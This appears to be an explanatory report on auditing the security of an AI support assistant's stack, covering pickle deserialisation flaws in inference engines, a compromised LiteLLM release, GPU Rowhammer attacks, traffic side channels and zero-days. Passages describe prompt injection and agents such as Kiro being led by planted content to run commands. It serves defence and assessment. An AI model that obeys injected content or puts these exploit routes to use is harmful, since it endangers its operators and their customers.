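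Ma and colleagues also checked whether other factors could explain the difference. After adjusting for one factor at a time, such as programming language or severity, they found that the odds of repairing a model-mediated flaw were a little under 60% of the odds for an ordinary one. When they adjusted for all the factors together, the figure rose to about 78%, for which they give no margin of error. The effect of the model itself may therefore be smaller than it appears from the raw averages.

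The human developers' patches are further evidence that model-mediated flaws take more work to fix. The median patch changed 43 lines for these flaws and 14 for ordinary ones.

For example, LlamaIndex, a library that connects models to documents and databases, had a flaw that let some database queries written by the model create files on the server. One repair tool blocked queries containing certain dangerous words, but this also blocked harmless queries in which one of those words was part of a name. The developers' own patch made the database refuse dangerous actions, however the query was worded. In the trial, patches most often failed because they kept the software working but left at least one variant of the attack open.

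The researchers fed the patched software malicious outputs prepared in advance instead of running a live model, which made the results repeatable. The trial therefore tested repairs to the code around a model, and its results do not carry over to the harder problem of repairing the model itself.

### How new the flaws are

Shifat and colleagues found no new class of coding weakness. The most common classes among their 295 advisories were code injection (24), command injection (22) and unsafe deserialisation (22). In an injection flaw, software treats text from an outsider as part of a command. All three are familiar from software unrelated to AI.

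However, a new problem can have an old label. MITRE's weakness catalogue has a category for AI, *Weaknesses That are Specific to AI/ML Technology*, which had four entries in April 2026. They cover inputs altered to fool recognition systems, failure to check generated output, prompt injection and unsafe settings for running a model. The whole catalogue contained 956 weaknesses in October, according to MITRE's *CWE Version 5.0 and Schema 8.0 Now Available!* (2026).

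The catalogue does not cleanly separate old weaknesses from new ones. Three of its four entries also appear in MITRE's *General Software Weaknesses that Appear in Products that Use or Support AI/ML*, a companion list of weaknesses that are supposed to be common outside AI. MITRE admits that attacks on AI are still difficult to distinguish from the weaknesses that make them possible.

MITRE classifies prompt injection as a type of command injection. In both, an outsider's text is treated as an instruction, but they can't be fixed in the same way. A database has a strict grammar, so a programmer can mark some text as data and be sure that the database will not execute it. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, and according to the catalogue entry that CIRCL reproduces, it often cannot tell which instructions are malicious. This seems to be a new problem, though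 it leads to familiar kinds of damage.

Studies of agents support this view. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent source code, describes familiar weaknesses that attackers could reach through the model's output. One was path traversal, in which a manipulated file name gives access to restricted files. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 180 security problems reported on GitHub about OpenClaw, a popular personal-assistant agent. Most were recurring failures at trust boundaries rather than isolated programming mistakes, and they matched both traditional weakness classes and causes specific to agents.

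One of CIRCL's 32 records is labelled as both ordinary command injection and prompt injection. It covers a flaw in Kiro Web, Amazon's AI programming service. Amazon disclosed in November 2026 that a stranger could have run commands in customers' online workspaces by getting the agent to repeat certain content. According to the record, the flaw depended on which language model the agent was using, and five examples are listed. A customer could therefore have become vulnerable by switching models, without any change to Kiro's code.

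## Checking the software that trains and serves the model

The search for inherited flaws can start with the software that trains and serves the model. The company fine-tunes the support assistant's model with a training framework and runs the finished model on an inference engine. Both load model files and need many smaller packages that other people wrote. Similar systems often also have a gateway, which passes requests to several models, and a vector database, which finds documents close in meaning to a question.

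Each of these components accepts some files, messages or users without checking them. The assessor has to find out what each one accepts unchecked and whether an attacker could supply it.

### Model files that run code

Training frameworks load their starting files without checking whether the files are safe. LLaMA-Factory, a popular fine-tuning framework, has a web page where users can enter the location of an adapter, a small file of changes to a model's parameters. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw (CVE-2025-53002) that let an attacker direct the framework to a malicious adapter. When the framework loaded the file, code hidden in it could run on the training machine.

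This is unsafe deserialisation, the same kind of flaw as the one in Hugging Face Transformers. Deserialisation rebuilds stored objects, and it also happens when programs exchange messages. Python's built-in pickle format stores instructions for rebuilding each object, and these instructions can call functions unrelated to the data. Whoever writes a malicious pickle file can therefore run code on the machine that loads it, with all the loading program's permissions.

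Checking data after loading it is too late. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-76850 Detail*, the inference engine LMDeploy did check that certain messages from other servers were of the expected type, but only after pickle had finished loading them.

Pickle is common in machine learning because Python is the field's main language and pickle can save almost any Python object without the programmer first describing its structure. Orca Security, which sells cloud-security software, says that developers on fast-moving projects choose pickle because they care more about performance than security. Smith and Ingram (2025) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory with no security product to sell, reach a similar conclusion in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*.

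The habit is especially risky in this field because people routinely download models from strangers. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that used pickle to run code. Protective measures followed, but models of this kind were still turning up there a year later.

Safer formats store only the parameters. A file in safetensors, the best-known of these formats, contains arrays of numbers and a short header listing their names, types and sizes. It has no instructions for rebuilding objects, so loading it cannot run code the way loading a pickle file can.

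A safe format helps only if the software refuses unsafe ones, because the attacker chooses which file to send. Keras, a library for building models, added a safe mode for files that contain custom code. Smith and Ingram point out that Keras still used its old, vulnerable loading code for files from older versions, so an attacker could send a file in the older format. In July 2026 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) reported a similar weakness in SGLang, a widely used inference engine, which could fall back to pickle when it loaded new parameters from a Hugging Face repository.

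Other risks remain even if the software accepts only safetensors files. The code that reads these files can have bugs. Some models also come with their own code, which a library will run if the user allows it. And the parameters may contain a backdoor, which no file format can prevent.

### Inference engines and private networks

A large model often runs on several processors or machines at once, and the processes exchange messages. Developers of inference engines have often assumed these messages would stay on a private network and left out authentication, the step in which software checks who is connecting.

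Whether a stranger can send such a message depends largely on which network addresses the service listens on. A service listening on every network interface accepts connections from any computer that can reach it, while one listening only on localhost, a machine's address for itself, accepts them only from programs on the same machine.

In February 2026, Orca found two SGLang components that listened on every interface, required no login and passed incoming data straight to pickle. Both flaws received a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. They affected only servers with certain features switched on, such as image generation, and not ordinary text-only servers. One component had a setting for the listening address, but the code ignored it, so an assessor who read only the settings could have concluded that the service was private.

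Several other engines had nearly the same flaw. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* traces this to copying between projects. The vulnerable SGLang file began with the words "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's Max Server borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. Oligo lists different outcomes for the projects it examined:

| Software | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON, a plain text format |
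| vLLM | Made a newer engine without the flaw the default |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a cryptographic check of who sent each message |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with MessagePack, a compact data format |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix |

Some of these repairs protect more than others. Replacing pickle removes the dangerous step. Checking the sender keeps strangers out, but someone who steals the key can probably still get through. Changing the default in vLLM presumably didn't protect anyone who kept using the old engine.

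In July 2026, about a year after the last repair on Oligo's list, OSV's *CVE-2026-63767* (2026) recorded that another engine, ktransformers, also used pickle in a service that required no login and was open on every network interface. Its developers have fixed the flaw.

Inference engines can also have flaws unrelated to pickle. CERT/CC's July notice covered six SGLang flaws. One let a stranger copy all the model's parameters from a server whose operator had set no API keys. Another, in a particular configuration, revealed the server's keys to anyone who asked for information about the server.

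### How often the same flaw recurs

Flaws can also recur without copying, when projects that write their own code for the same job make the same mistake. Dong and colleagues looked for such cases among 251 publicly disclosed flaws in 18 AI infrastructure projects. They found enough public detail on 232 of the flaws to see how an attacker could trigger them.

They grouped the flaws by the job the software was doing and the type of mistake. The strongest patterns across projects were:

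- 16 flaws in four projects that let requests exhaust a server's resources
- 13 flaws in four projects that let users get around access controls
- 11 flaws in seven projects that let an attacker choose a web address for the server to fetch, which can expose internal systems
- 9 flaws in five projects that involved unsafe deserialisation when loading a model

These four patterns cover 49 of the 232 flaws, or about a fifth. Flaws therefore recur often enough to make checking for recurrence worthwhile, but these figures do not show that most flaws recur.

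Dong and colleagues then built a tool that uses AI agents to search for new versions of a known flaw. They gave it eight published flaws and 20 projects to search. It reported 31 possible flaws, of which 24 were real. One was in ms-swift, a fine-tuning framework that does much the same job as LLaMA-Factory. It had the same problem with adapter files, but the path from the web page to the unsafe loading step was different, so a tool that looked for copied code could easily have missed it.

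In this test and a separate one on the OpenClaw agent, the tool found more than 20 previously unknown flaws. Developers had acknowledged 11 of them, and four had CVE numbers. The researchers chose well-documented flaws and projects with similar counterparts, so the tool would probably find fewer in a random selection.

A published flaw in one engine gives an assessor good reason to check whether the company's own engine has the same feature. Attackers can make the same comparison, and tools like this one make it easier.

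### The intrusion at NEAR AI

NEAR AI sells access to open models and advertises the privacy of its service. In November 2026, an intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's inference servers. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), dated 9 November, describes what happened next.

The intruder used the inference server to gain access to other parts of the company's infrastructure. They downloaded the names and email addresses of about 100 users, along with some users' plan and balance details, from a system behind a chat product that NEAR AI had already deprecated. They also got into 18 agents on an older deployment and took chat histories, settings and logs. Logs also exposed the API keys of two other customers.

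On 8 November, the intruder could also have read customers' requests while the server was processing them, including requests in a confidential mode. That mode uses hardware to hide data from the server's operator, but it cannot protect the data from a flaw in the software inside the protected area. NEAR AI found no sign that the intruder had opened conversations stored in the chat product or files uploaded to it.

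The confirmed losses came largely from older systems that an inference server should not have been able to reach. NEAR AI does not explain why access to one server also gave access to those systems. If they had been shut down or properly separated, the SGLang flaw would probably have done less damage, although it would still have exposed live requests.

It is unclear whether NEAR AI could have patched the flaw in time. The company does not give a CVE number, but it reported the flaw to the SGLang project, which suggests it thought the flaw was new.

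CERT/CC had warned about SGLang in general, publishing four notices between March and July 2026 that covered 13 flaws. The March notice included the flaws that Orca had found. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) added three in May. CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026) added one on 16 July, and the notice with six more came out two weeks later. No official patch was available for any of the 13 when CERT/CC or Orca first described them. By July, the project had started to replace pickle but still used it by default for messages between processes.

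A company that used SGLang therefore could not rely on patching alone. It could still have followed CERT/CC's other advice to keep the service away from untrusted networks and disable unused features.

### The LMCache flaw and its fix

LMCache is an add-on that speeds up inference engines by storing intermediate results for reuse. On 7 October 2026, the security vendor JFrog disclosed a flaw in it (CVE-2026-105192) with a severity score of 9.8. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reported that an attacker could run code on the cache server by sending a single network message, without logging in. No fixed version existed.

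The flaw affected LMCache only when it ran as a separate server, which by default accepted connections only from the same machine (localhost). However, the project's own example for Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, opened the server on every network interface. The official container images (ready-made packages of the software) also ran it as root, the account with full control. An operator who copied the official examples could therefore be much more exposed than one who kept the defaults.

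OffSeq's *LMCache* (2026), a vulnerability listing dated 16 October, gives version 0.5.6 as the first safe release, so operators waited at most nine days for a fix. The new version no longer uses pickle for these messages and accepts only a fixed list of data types. Its example deployments listen on localhost, and its containers no longer run as root.

The old version already used MessagePack, which Modular had adopted as a safer replacement for pickle, but it allowed one type of message to contain pickle data. An assessor who asked the developers which format they used might have been told "MessagePack" and missed the flaw.

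Version 0.5.6 may not fix all of LMCache's security flaws. vuln.today's *Lmcache* lists four others from 7 October in services that require no login, and does not mark any of them as patched. The most serious lets anyone who can reach one of the services run commands. The Hacker News reported that test versions of 0.5.6 had restricted one administrative server to localhost, so the listing may understate what the release fixed. Until the developers confirm what it fixed, operators should keep all these services off open networks.

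### Gateways and vector databases

A gateway gives a company's applications a single place to send requests for many models. It usually stores the keys for all the models, so one break-in can expose every account. It also has to distinguish trusted requests from untrusted ones.

Suriq's *GPUStack CVE-2026-102895* (2026) describes a flaw in GPUStack, which manages the machines that run models. Anyone could get administrator rights if GPUStack ran on the same machine as a reverse proxy, which receives requests from outside and passes them on to internal software. The likely cause is that GPUStack trusted local requests, and everything that came through the proxy looked local. The US government lists the flaw among vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Suriq, which sells security monitoring, advises operators to install version 2.2.2, then revoke any API keys that intruders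 created and replace their own cloud passwords.

A gateway also depends on the security of the companies that run the models. OpenRouter sends customers' requests to many hosting companies. Some promise not to keep any data, but an intruder can still copy prompts as they arrive. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers stole prompts from three of the hosting companies. OpenRouter then removed 125 of its connections to hosted models from the list of those that qualified for the promise not to keep data.

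Vector databases rely on the applications that query them to check requests. The LlamaIndex library has separate modules for different databases, and Dong and colleagues found more than 17 variants of the same injection flaw in the modules' database commands. The flaw could let a customer read or change other people's records by asking a question. Each module has to be repaired separately, so the assessor has to check the one the company uses. The assessor should also try to query the database directly, because the application's checks are useless if the database accepts queries from anyone on the network.

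### A compromised package

Companies that install AI software trust everyone who can publish a new version of it or of the packages it depends on. For example, in October 2026 a malicious version of LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway, appeared on PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, and on Docker, where people download ready-to-run software. *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that this version, 1.107.0, stole cloud logins, developers' secrets and AI keys.

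Alum (2026) explains in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 Compromised* that the malicious code used a Python feature that runs code whenever Python starts. Anyone who installed the package could therefore have their keys stolen when they next used Python, even for something unrelated. Alum advised users to go back to version 1.106.2 and replace their keys. Removing the package was not enough, because the thief could keep using any key that still worked.

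About a week earlier, Fadilpašić (2026), in *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, had reported separate flaws in LiteLLM and told users to patch immediately. Companies that always installed the newest version risked installing the malicious one, but those that never updated kept the earlier flaws.

An attacker does not always need to take over the real package. Smith and Ingram describe a late 2022 attack on PyTorch, a framework for building and training models. PyTorch's test versions depended on a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch developers published in their own collection. Someone put a malicious package with the same name on PyPI. The standard installation tool gave priority to PyPI, so it installed the malicious package, which collected usernames, settings and personal files.

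### How many AI servers are open to strangers

Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 AI endpoints (addresses that accept requests) exposed on the internet. Only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, where the web server asks for credentials before letting a request through.

Attackers could not necessarily take over the other 98%. Some software accepts the connection and asks for a key later, and some endpoints may be public demonstrations or decoys that researchers set up to study attackers. The count is therefore a better measure of how many endpoints a stranger could find than of how many a stranger could misuse.

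ZeroMQ, the messaging software behind the copied flaws, sends a recognisable greeting when another computer connects. Oligo searched the internet for that greeting and found thousands of exposed connections. Much software outside AI also uses ZeroMQ, and Oligo says only that some of the connections clearly belonged to working inference servers.

Mysterium sells private network connections and Oligo sells software that detects attacks, so both have a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. Their findings may be correct, but neither figure is a reliable estimate of how many AI servers are vulnerable. An assessor doesn't need such an estimate, because scanning the addresses of the company being assessed will give a direct answer.

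### Checks for the support assistant

The assessor first makes an inventory of every component and its exact version, including training scripts, add-ons and old deployments that still run. The inventory should also show which components are used together, because some flaws depend on the combination. One flaw, for example, let a malformed request crash vLLM, but only on servers connected to LMCache. An inventory will miss copied code, since an entry for SGLang does not show which parts came from vLLM. It will also miss forgotten machines unless the assessor compares it with cloud bills and network records.

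Next, the assessor scans from the internet and from another machine inside the company's network to find out which services other computers can reach. Checking the settings is not enough, because they can be wrong or have no effect. A scan shows only what was open at the time, so it can miss a service that starts when someone switches on a new feature. It also does not show what an intruder could reach from the inference server itself.

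The assessor then tries to use each reachable service without logging in. The test should cover services that normally only other programs use, and requests sent through the company's own proxy. It will not detect stolen keys, which look like legitimate ones, and it may miss a flaw in code that runs before the service checks the login.

The assessor needs to know every file format that the training framework and inference engine will accept. The company can convert the downloaded model to safetensors on an isolated machine, then block pickle files everywhere else. Checking file formats does not cover what the model learned or the messages between processes, where most of the inference-engine flaws described above occurred.

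The next step is version pinning, in which the company records the exact version of each package along with a checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. Each installation then uses the same files, so a malicious new release cannot get in automatically. Pinning does not help if the chosen version was already malicious. Smith and Ingram describe weaknesses in TensorFlow's build system that could have let an attacker create malicious official releases with valid checksums. Pinned versions also keep their known flaws until somebody updates them. The shop chain could wait a few days before routine updates and review urgent security fixes individually.

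Finally, the assessor checks what each component is allowed to do. The inference engine does not need root access, the refund tool's password or a connection to the old ticket database. Removing these permissions limits what an intruder can do after exploiting a flaw that the other checks missed. But the engine has to read customers' emails to answer them, so an intruder who controls it can read them too.

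## Checking the hardware and the isolation around it

Hardware needs checking as well as software, because it can make errors or fail to keep its users apart. Most known hardware faults are older than today's AI systems. For example, researchers have known for over a decade that a program can corrupt data in a computer's memory that it has no permission to change.

AI systems have these faults too because they use the same kinds of chips, but the effects can differ. A large model's parameters take up many gigabytes of memory while the model runs, and every answer depends on them. One corrupted value can therefore affect every customer until somebody reloads the model. Cloud providers sometimes let several customers share a GPU, so a stranger's program can run on the same GPU as the company's model.

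Smith and Ingram point out that someone who attacks an AI system may only want to make it slower or less accurate, and that a small hardware fault can be enough to do this.

### Flipping bits in a model

GPU memory stores each bit as an electrical charge in a tiny cell, and the cells lie in rows. If a program reads one row many thousands of times in quick succession, cells in nearby rows can leak charge, which flips some of their bits. Security researchers call this Rowhammer. The attacker reads only their own memory, so the usual access checks do not stop the attack.

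*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete graphics card, the NVIDIA A6000. This workstation card has 48 GB of GDDR6 memory, and cloud providers also rent it out. The attack could flip eight bits in the four sections of memory tested.

The researchers then attacked five image-recognition models. The attacker's program and the model took turns on the same GPU, and the card's error correction was off. They made 50 attempts per model, moving the model in memory each time so that the bit flip hit a different parameter. The most damaging attempt on each model left it almost useless. ResNet50's accuracy, for example, fell from 80.26% to 0.02%.

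A single bit can do this because of how computers store numbers. The models used a 16-bit format, FP16, which has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. The actual power of two is the stored exponent minus 15. For 0.5, which is 2⁻¹, the stored exponent is 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the highest exponent bit adds 16, making the stored exponent 30, so the parameter becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the lowest fraction bit would only change 0.5 to about 0.5005.

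Flipping the highest exponent bit multiplies almost any parameter between −1 and 1 by 65,536. In the experiment, two flips that hit this bit ruined all five models, while two that hit fraction bits changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Many language models use another 16-bit format, BF16, which has eight exponent bits. In BF16, the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026), which examines memory that inference engines share between requests, also ranks exponent bits as changing a BF16 value most.

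The accuracy figures come from the worst of 50 attempts, but with one of the flips, eight attempts were enough to cut the models' accuracy by over 99% on average. A model that fails this badly is easy to notice, so the attack is better suited to disrupting a service than to secretly changing its answers.

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair errors. Turning on ECC stopped GPUHammer, but it also used 6.5% of the card's memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%, which helps explain why ECC is often off by default. NVIDIA endorsed this defence in a July 2025 notice, which The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) quotes.

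### Getting past error correction

In 2026, three research teams used Rowhammer on the GPU's page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory each program can use. This makes the attack more powerful, because an attacker who changes the right record can read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other customers' data.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) used this access to copy a language model's parameters. They also changed one instruction in the library that did the calculations, which cut other models' accuracy from as much as 80% to zero. Checking the models' parameters would not have revealed that change.

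They then took full control of the host computer, even with its IOMMU switched on. An IOMMU is hardware that limits which parts of main memory a GPU can reach. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) reports that the other two teams, whose attacks are called GDDRHammer and GeForge, also took control of the host, but only with the IOMMU off, which is the default in the computer's start-up settings.

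Turning on ECC still stopped all three attacks. Later in 2026, Lin, Qu and colleagues found a way past ECC in *GPUThor*. They worked out how the memory's built-in Rowhammer defence behaves and, on four NVIDIA workstation cards with ECC off, produced between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer.

With so many flips, several can land in the same 16-byte block. The ECC on these cards corrects one wrong bit per block and detects two, but it can treat three wrong bits as one and change a correct bit. The team could test this only on their own A6000, because the cloud provider that supplied the other cards did not let customers turn ECC on.

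On the A6000, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour. Each error stops every program on the GPU until somebody resets the card. Lin and colleagues estimate that an attacker could keep a cloud machine out of service for about five and a half hours a day. Within 18 hours, the card had enough errors to qualify for replacement as defective.

The team also took control of the host with ECC on. A single triple-bit error was enough, even with the IOMMU on. Double-bit errors worked only with the IOMMU off, because the GPU stops all programs about ten milliseconds after detecting one. Before either attack, the team needed about four days to find suitable bits on that particular card.

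The method caused no bit flips on the other cards tested, including NVIDIA's A10, A30, L4 and L40. The GPUHammer team had found none on the A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory. These cards may still be vulnerable to a better attack, since GPUThor succeeded where earlier methods had failed. For now, the risk to the support assistant depends heavily on which GPU the company rents.

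According to OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power among researchers, NVIDIA currently advises operators to turn on ECC and the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. A driver update alone does not remove the problem. GPUThor has no CVE number, so a scanner that only compares installed software with the CVE list will not report it.

Monitoring for errors also has limits. According to Lin and colleagues, the count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand, and the hardware records triple-bit errors as successfully corrected.

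### Data left in GPU memory

A GPU can also leak data while working normally. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) describes a flaw (CVE-2023-4969) in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear a small, fast area of memory between programs, so one program could read what another had left there. On an AMD card running a language model with seven billion parameters, about 181 MB leaked for each question, which was enough for Trail of Bits to reconstruct the model's answers with few mistakes.

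The attacker had to run a program on the same machine, and the victim had to use a model that the attacker could identify and download. Trail of Bits also replaced one calculation in the inference engine with its own version to keep the demonstration simple, so it did not test the software exactly as users ran it.

Vendors have largely fixed the flaw, but unevenly. Apple fixed it in the A17 and M3 processors, while a MacBook Air with the older M2 was still vulnerable in January 2024. Qualcomm released a patch for some devices, and Imagination released a fix in December 2023. NVIDIA and Arm said their current GPUs did not have the flaw.

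AMD began releasing updates in May 2024. More than a year later, its notice about the flaw, *GPU Memory Leaks*, still listed some updates for October 2025. The updates add a mode that clears data between programs and prevents programs from running on the GPU at the same time. An administrator has to turn this mode on, and AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that several programs share. An assessor therefore has to check the setting as well as the driver version.

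### What encrypted traffic gives away

A side channel is an indirect source of information about a secret, such as the time a calculation takes. Encryption hides the contents of internet traffic, but usually not the size and timing of its packets. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) attributes such leaks to systems that put efficiency first, and finds no defect in the encryption itself.

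Chatbots usually send an answer in small pieces while the model is still producing it, so the pattern of packets depends on the answer. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, tested whether an eavesdropper could use this pattern to recognise the topic of a conversation. The eavesdropper would need to see the user's network traffic, as an internet provider can, but not to break the encryption.

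The researchers collected traffic from 28 language models and trained software to pick out questions about money laundering. They then simulated a search in which other conversations outnumbered the target ones by 10,000 to 1. For many of the models, the software found 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. An eavesdropper would miss most of the target conversations but could be fairly confident about the ones the software picked out.

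The researchers told the providers about the attack before publishing. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random text of varying length to each piece of an answer, and Mistral made a similar change. In the researchers' tests, such measures weakened the attack but did not stop it.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a different secret, the identity of the model behind a service. Rewording the prompts reduced identification accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%. The attack combines packet sizes, timing and bursts, so a good defence has to disguise the whole pattern of traffic.

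These leaks share features of both categories of flaw. They occur only when the model produces an answer, but the attacker does not influence that answer, and developers can reduce the leak in ordinary network code. For the support assistant, the simplest defence is to send each reply in one piece. An eavesdropper could still see the reply's length, but that reveals much less, and few of a shop's customers ask about anything as sensitive as money laundering.

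### Containers, virtual machines and confidential computing

A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the machine. All the containers on a machine share one operating system, so a flaw in that system can let a program escape from its container. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and software called a hypervisor keeps it apart from other virtual machines. This is usually a stronger barrier than a container, but whoever controls the hypervisor, normally the cloud provider, can read the virtual machine's memory.

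Confidential computing is meant to keep the provider out as well. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory, and some NVIDIA GPUs extend the protection to the computations they run. Before sending any data, the customer can ask for attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the hardware and software running.

Programs in separate containers may still share GPU memory, which GPUHammer exploits. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each customer a separate part of the memory, and its confidential computing assigns whole GPUs to a single virtual machine. Lin and colleagues concluded that either arrangement would prevent GPUHammer from changing another customer's data, but they left experiments on both to future work.

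Isolation software can also have flaws. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit needs extensive permissions on the host to give containers access to GPUs. In July 2025, NVIDIA disclosed a flaw in the toolkit (CVE-2025-23266), which the security company Wiz had discovered. It had a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. A malicious container could use the flaw to take control of the host, and from there an attacker could reach other customers' data and models.

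This was an inherited flaw in ordinary software, and version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixed it. AI services were particularly exposed because they are the main users of GPUs in containers. The damage also depended on how the provider separated its customers. If each customer's containers run inside that customer's own virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container still has to escape from the virtual machine.

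Attacks on confidential computing usually require more access than an ordinary cloud customer has. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024) divides attackers into four levels. The weakest can only use the system remotely. Above them are attackers who control privileged software such as the hypervisor, those who can take measurements from the hardware, and those who can physically handle the machine.

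Heckler, a 2024 attack from ETH Zurich, assumes a malicious hypervisor but needs no physical access. In 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access. Using less than $1,000 worth of equipment, they attached a device to a server's memory and extracted the secret keys used for attestation. With those keys, an attacker could pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one, even when the customer asked for a protected NVIDIA GPU. Intel and AMD consider physical attacks of this kind out of scope for their products.

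Another customer who only rents space on the same machine cannot carry out either attack. Both matter if the shop chain wants protection against the cloud provider or its staff, which is the main reason to pay for confidential computing. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the protected software needs neither kind of access, as the NEAR AI intrusion showed.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all the demonstrations of bit flips, leftover memory and traffic analysis described here with their own equipment or accounts. None of the demonstrations was a criminal attack on a real victim.

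This is weaker evidence than it would be for ordinary break-ins, because the attacks are hard to notice. Trail of Bits says victims have very few ways to tell whether someone has read their leftover GPU memory. An eavesdropper who records traffic leaves no trace on the server, and an operator could easily mistake a crash caused by Rowhammer for a faulty card.

Even so, these attacks are probably rare, because easier ones exist. GPUThor needed days of preparation on one specific card, while some of the pickle flaws in inference engines let a stranger run code by sending a single network message.

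However, Rowhammer may become easier to use. The code for GPUHammer and GPUBreach is already public, and the GPUThor team planned to release its code on 15 November 2026, according to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*.

### Choices for the support assistant

The assessor can reasonably check the hardware after looking for exposed services and unpatched software. Most available protections cost money or slow the system down, and none protects against everything.

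| Choice | Protects against | Leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dedicated machine | Neighbours who flip bits, read leftover data or escape from a container | Malicious code in the company's own software, and the provider | The price of the whole machine, even when it is idle |
| ECC | Isolated bit flips | Several flips in one block | On the A6000, 3% to 10% of speed and about 6.5% of memory |
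| IOMMU | Most of the published routes from the GPU to the host | GPUBreach with ECC off, and GPUThor with a triple-bit error | Mainly the work of checking, since the provider may control it |
| Confidential computing with attestation | A provider that reads data or runs the wrong software | Physical attacks and flaws in the protected software | Suitable GPUs, and staff to check the signed statements |
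| Firmware, driver and toolkit updates | Known flaws such as CVE-2025-23266 | Rowhammer | Testing and restarts |

A dedicated machine is probably the best value for the shop chain, because it keeps out hostile neighbours whatever method they use. Providers have the least reason to encourage this option because, as The Next Web points out, part of the cloud business depends on selling shared GPU time. If the chain cannot afford a whole machine, it can ask for a GPU with separate memory for each customer.

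A dedicated machine still needs ECC. The GPUThor attack on the host needs only an ordinary program that can use the GPU, and a compromised package like the malicious LiteLLM release could supply one. The assessor should therefore find out which GPU the company rents and whether ECC and the IOMMU are on. The status tool that comes with NVIDIA's driver shows the ECC setting, but the assessor may have to ask the provider about the IOMMU.

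Attestation is worth the trouble only if the company does not want to trust the provider with customers' emails. The company's software then has to check the signed statement automatically and send no data if the check fails. It also has to update its list of approved versions after every firmware update, or the check will reject machines that are working properly.

The company can also check the model for damage with little effort, by asking the assistant the same questions every day and comparing the answers with earlier ones. This would reveal a failure as severe as those in the GPUHammer experiment, but it could miss a subtle change. If only the parameters in memory are damaged, reloading the model from a clean file repairs them.

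## Preparing for flaws nobody has reported yet

An assessor who checks the support assistant's software and hardware will mostly find flaws that somebody has already described, and the assistant almost certainly has others. The shop chain cannot patch a flaw that nobody has reported, but it can estimate how often it will be exposed to such flaws and limit what an intruder could do.

### The life of a zero-day

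A developer may write faulty code or choose an unsafe design, and the flaw may go unnoticed for years after users install the software. A researcher who discovers it will usually report it privately to the developers, who release a patch with a public notice. An attacker who discovers it first can use it immediately, and the developers may learn about it only from a victim. A company remains exposed until it installs the patch, which may be long after the patch is released.

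An inventory of components can reveal a flaw only after the flaw is published, because the assessor compares each component's version with lists of published flaws. A component with no match may be sound or may have several undiscovered flaws. The inventory is most useful on the day a flaw becomes public, because the company can then see at once whether it runs the affected version.

A flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, shows how long the earlier part can last. A team from Compass Security demonstrated the flaw at a contest on 14 May 2026. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) gives 2 June as the date of the report to OpenAI and 10 September as the date of publication. For almost four months, an inventory listing a fully updated copy of Codex would have shown nothing wrong. OpenAI has fixed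 the flaw, possibly some time before the notice came out.

Zero-days can also occur in supporting software that an assessor might not consider part of an AI system. OpenAI's July 2026 test incident involved a zero-day in a package cache, which stores copies of software packages, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

### What contestants broke at Pwn2Own

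Pwn2Own is a contest in which security researchers attack fully updated products on stage, within a time limit. They win money for previously unknown flaws. The Zero Day Initiative, part of the security company Trend Micro, organises the contest.

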